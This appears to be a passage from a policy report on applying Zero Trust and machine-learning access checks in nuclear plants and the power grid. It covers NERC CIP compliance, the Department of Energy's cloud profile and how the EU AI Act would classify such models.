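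According to the reports, present practice at operating nuclear plants is far from Zero Trust. A user or device that has gained access to one security level usually does not have to be checked again within it. Operators also tend to assume that equipment behind a data diode is secure, and may underestimate the risk from insiders. During the project, the researchers added a fifth principle to their original four: security decisions must not affect the plant's safety functions. When an existing plant adds new technology, they recommend assessing the new risk, updating the plant's policies, adding protective measures and then monitoring them.

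The reports show a potential licence applicant which questions the regulator's staff consider important, including how a trust score is calculated and what happens when it is wrong. They do not change the regulations, and a plant cannot cite them as approval for a particular access check.

In car charging, the PNNL service and the Bradford framework have not progressed beyond a prototype and a simulation. A charging operator could fill the gap with a fairly short report that gave the number of stations, the length of the trial, the commands the model could block, and the number of legitimate sessions it did block. A vendor's customer list is much weaker evidence, because customers may have left the product's blocking function switched off.

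### What NERC's CIP standards require

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are the binding rules for the North American bulk grid. They cover systems that matter to it, such as large power plants, transmission substations and their control centres. They generally don't cover home batteries and car chargers, although an intruder who controls thousands of these devices can shift as much power as a large generator.

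The standards rely on an electronic security perimeter, a defined boundary around a group of critical systems. They can coexist with Zero Trust, which the NERC white paper treats as an addition to the perimeter. A utility that checks every command still has to maintain the perimeter and prove to auditors that it does.

Access rules that can move a device across the perimeter complicate compliance audits. If software moves an unpatched workstation to a quarantine network outside the perimeter, the workstation's compliance status can change within seconds. The utility then cannot give an auditor a simple list of the devices that were inside the perimeter in a given month. NERC advises utilities to document a normal "base state" and the "deviation states" that their policies can produce.

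If a learned model triggers the move, the boundary depends partly on the model's score, so the utility would need to record the score, the model version and the reason for each move. CISA and its partners warn in their AI principles that regulations may require a robust audit trail of AI decisions, which can be hard to produce.

A utility can more easily show who may have access if it keeps its written roles. NERC considers the process for assigning permissions to roles the most suitable evidence that a utility controls electronic access, and treats device health, the time of day and past behaviour as additional criteria. A machine-learning model that can only remove access fits this arrangement, because the auditor can still check the table of roles. If a model replaced the roles, the utility would lose the evidence NERC considers most suitable.

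Every new component also adds compliance work. NERC wants utilities to give gateways and certificate servers the same consideration under the standards as their existing access-control systems. A server that runs a learned model and can deny access to critical equipment would probably need the same treatment. The utility should account for this work when deciding whether to use the model or add a few more written rules.

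The CIP-015 standard requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the perimeter. This is close to the Zero Trust idea that an intruder may already be inside, although monitoring alone doesn't block an intruder. EPRI argues that its passive phase, which only raises alerts, would support compliance and could continue indefinitely. If so, a utility could use a learned model to help meet the standard without letting the model control access.

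Virtual machines cause a related problem because one server can run several of them and software can move them between networks, so a boundary drawn around physical equipment may no longer match what is running inside it. NERC has a long-running project to adapt the standards, and a 2020 webinar in that project covered Zero Trust and CIP-005, the standard on perimeters. A utility that plans to move virtual machines automatically should first confirm which version of the standards applies to it.

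### Running the check in a cloud

The Department of Energy's cloud profile is relevant to any utility that wants to rent computing power for its policy engine or model. According to Ampyx Cyber, it covers both utilities that run their own OT software on rented servers and those that buy a finished service from a vendor, which may itself depend on another company's cloud.

The second arrangement is riskier for an access check because the utility may not know everything its vendor depends on. If the vendor's cloud provider has an outage, the utility could be unable to make access decisions even though its own network and the vendor's software work. The profile helps by separating the customer's responsibilities from the provider's. It has 56 lists of measures for providers, which a utility can give to a vendor before signing a contract.

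The 244-page profile describes the risks and protective measures for each part of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Its planning process includes a formal decision on whether to use a cloud at all, and deciding against one is acceptable. Experts from utilities including Duke Energy and Southern California Edison worked on it with cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The cloud companies want to sell their services to utilities, so it is reassuring that the profile does not assume every OT function belongs in a cloud.

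The profile is voluntary, and the department states that it is not for regulatory use. Ampyx Cyber found only one mention of the CIP standards in the main text, concerning incident reports. Following the profile therefore does not show that a cloud-hosted access check complies with CIP. The utility has to determine compliance separately, preferably before it moves the logs and credentials to the provider.

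### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. These systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity.

Whether a learned access check counts as a safety component depends on its purpose. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes", so a model that only looks for stolen credentials should fall outside the category. But the Act's definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and a false denial of access during an emergency could do that. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the exclusion will probably apply, but this is not certain.

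The answer also depends on what else the model does:

| Function of the model | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Flags logins that may use stolen credentials | Excluded, because its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Prevents a breaker from energising a line where a crew is working | High-risk, because it protects people |
| Combines both concerns in one trust score | Difficult to exclude, because cybersecurity is not its only purpose |

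A utility can reduce the uncertainty by keeping the two functions separate, using a written rule that checks work tags to protect the crew and a model that looks only for intruders. The Act generally does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for this category. A utility should check the current law before relying on either date. If it is buying a system that will run for ten years or more, it should ask the supplier for the required records and controls now, since the duties may apply for most of the system's life.
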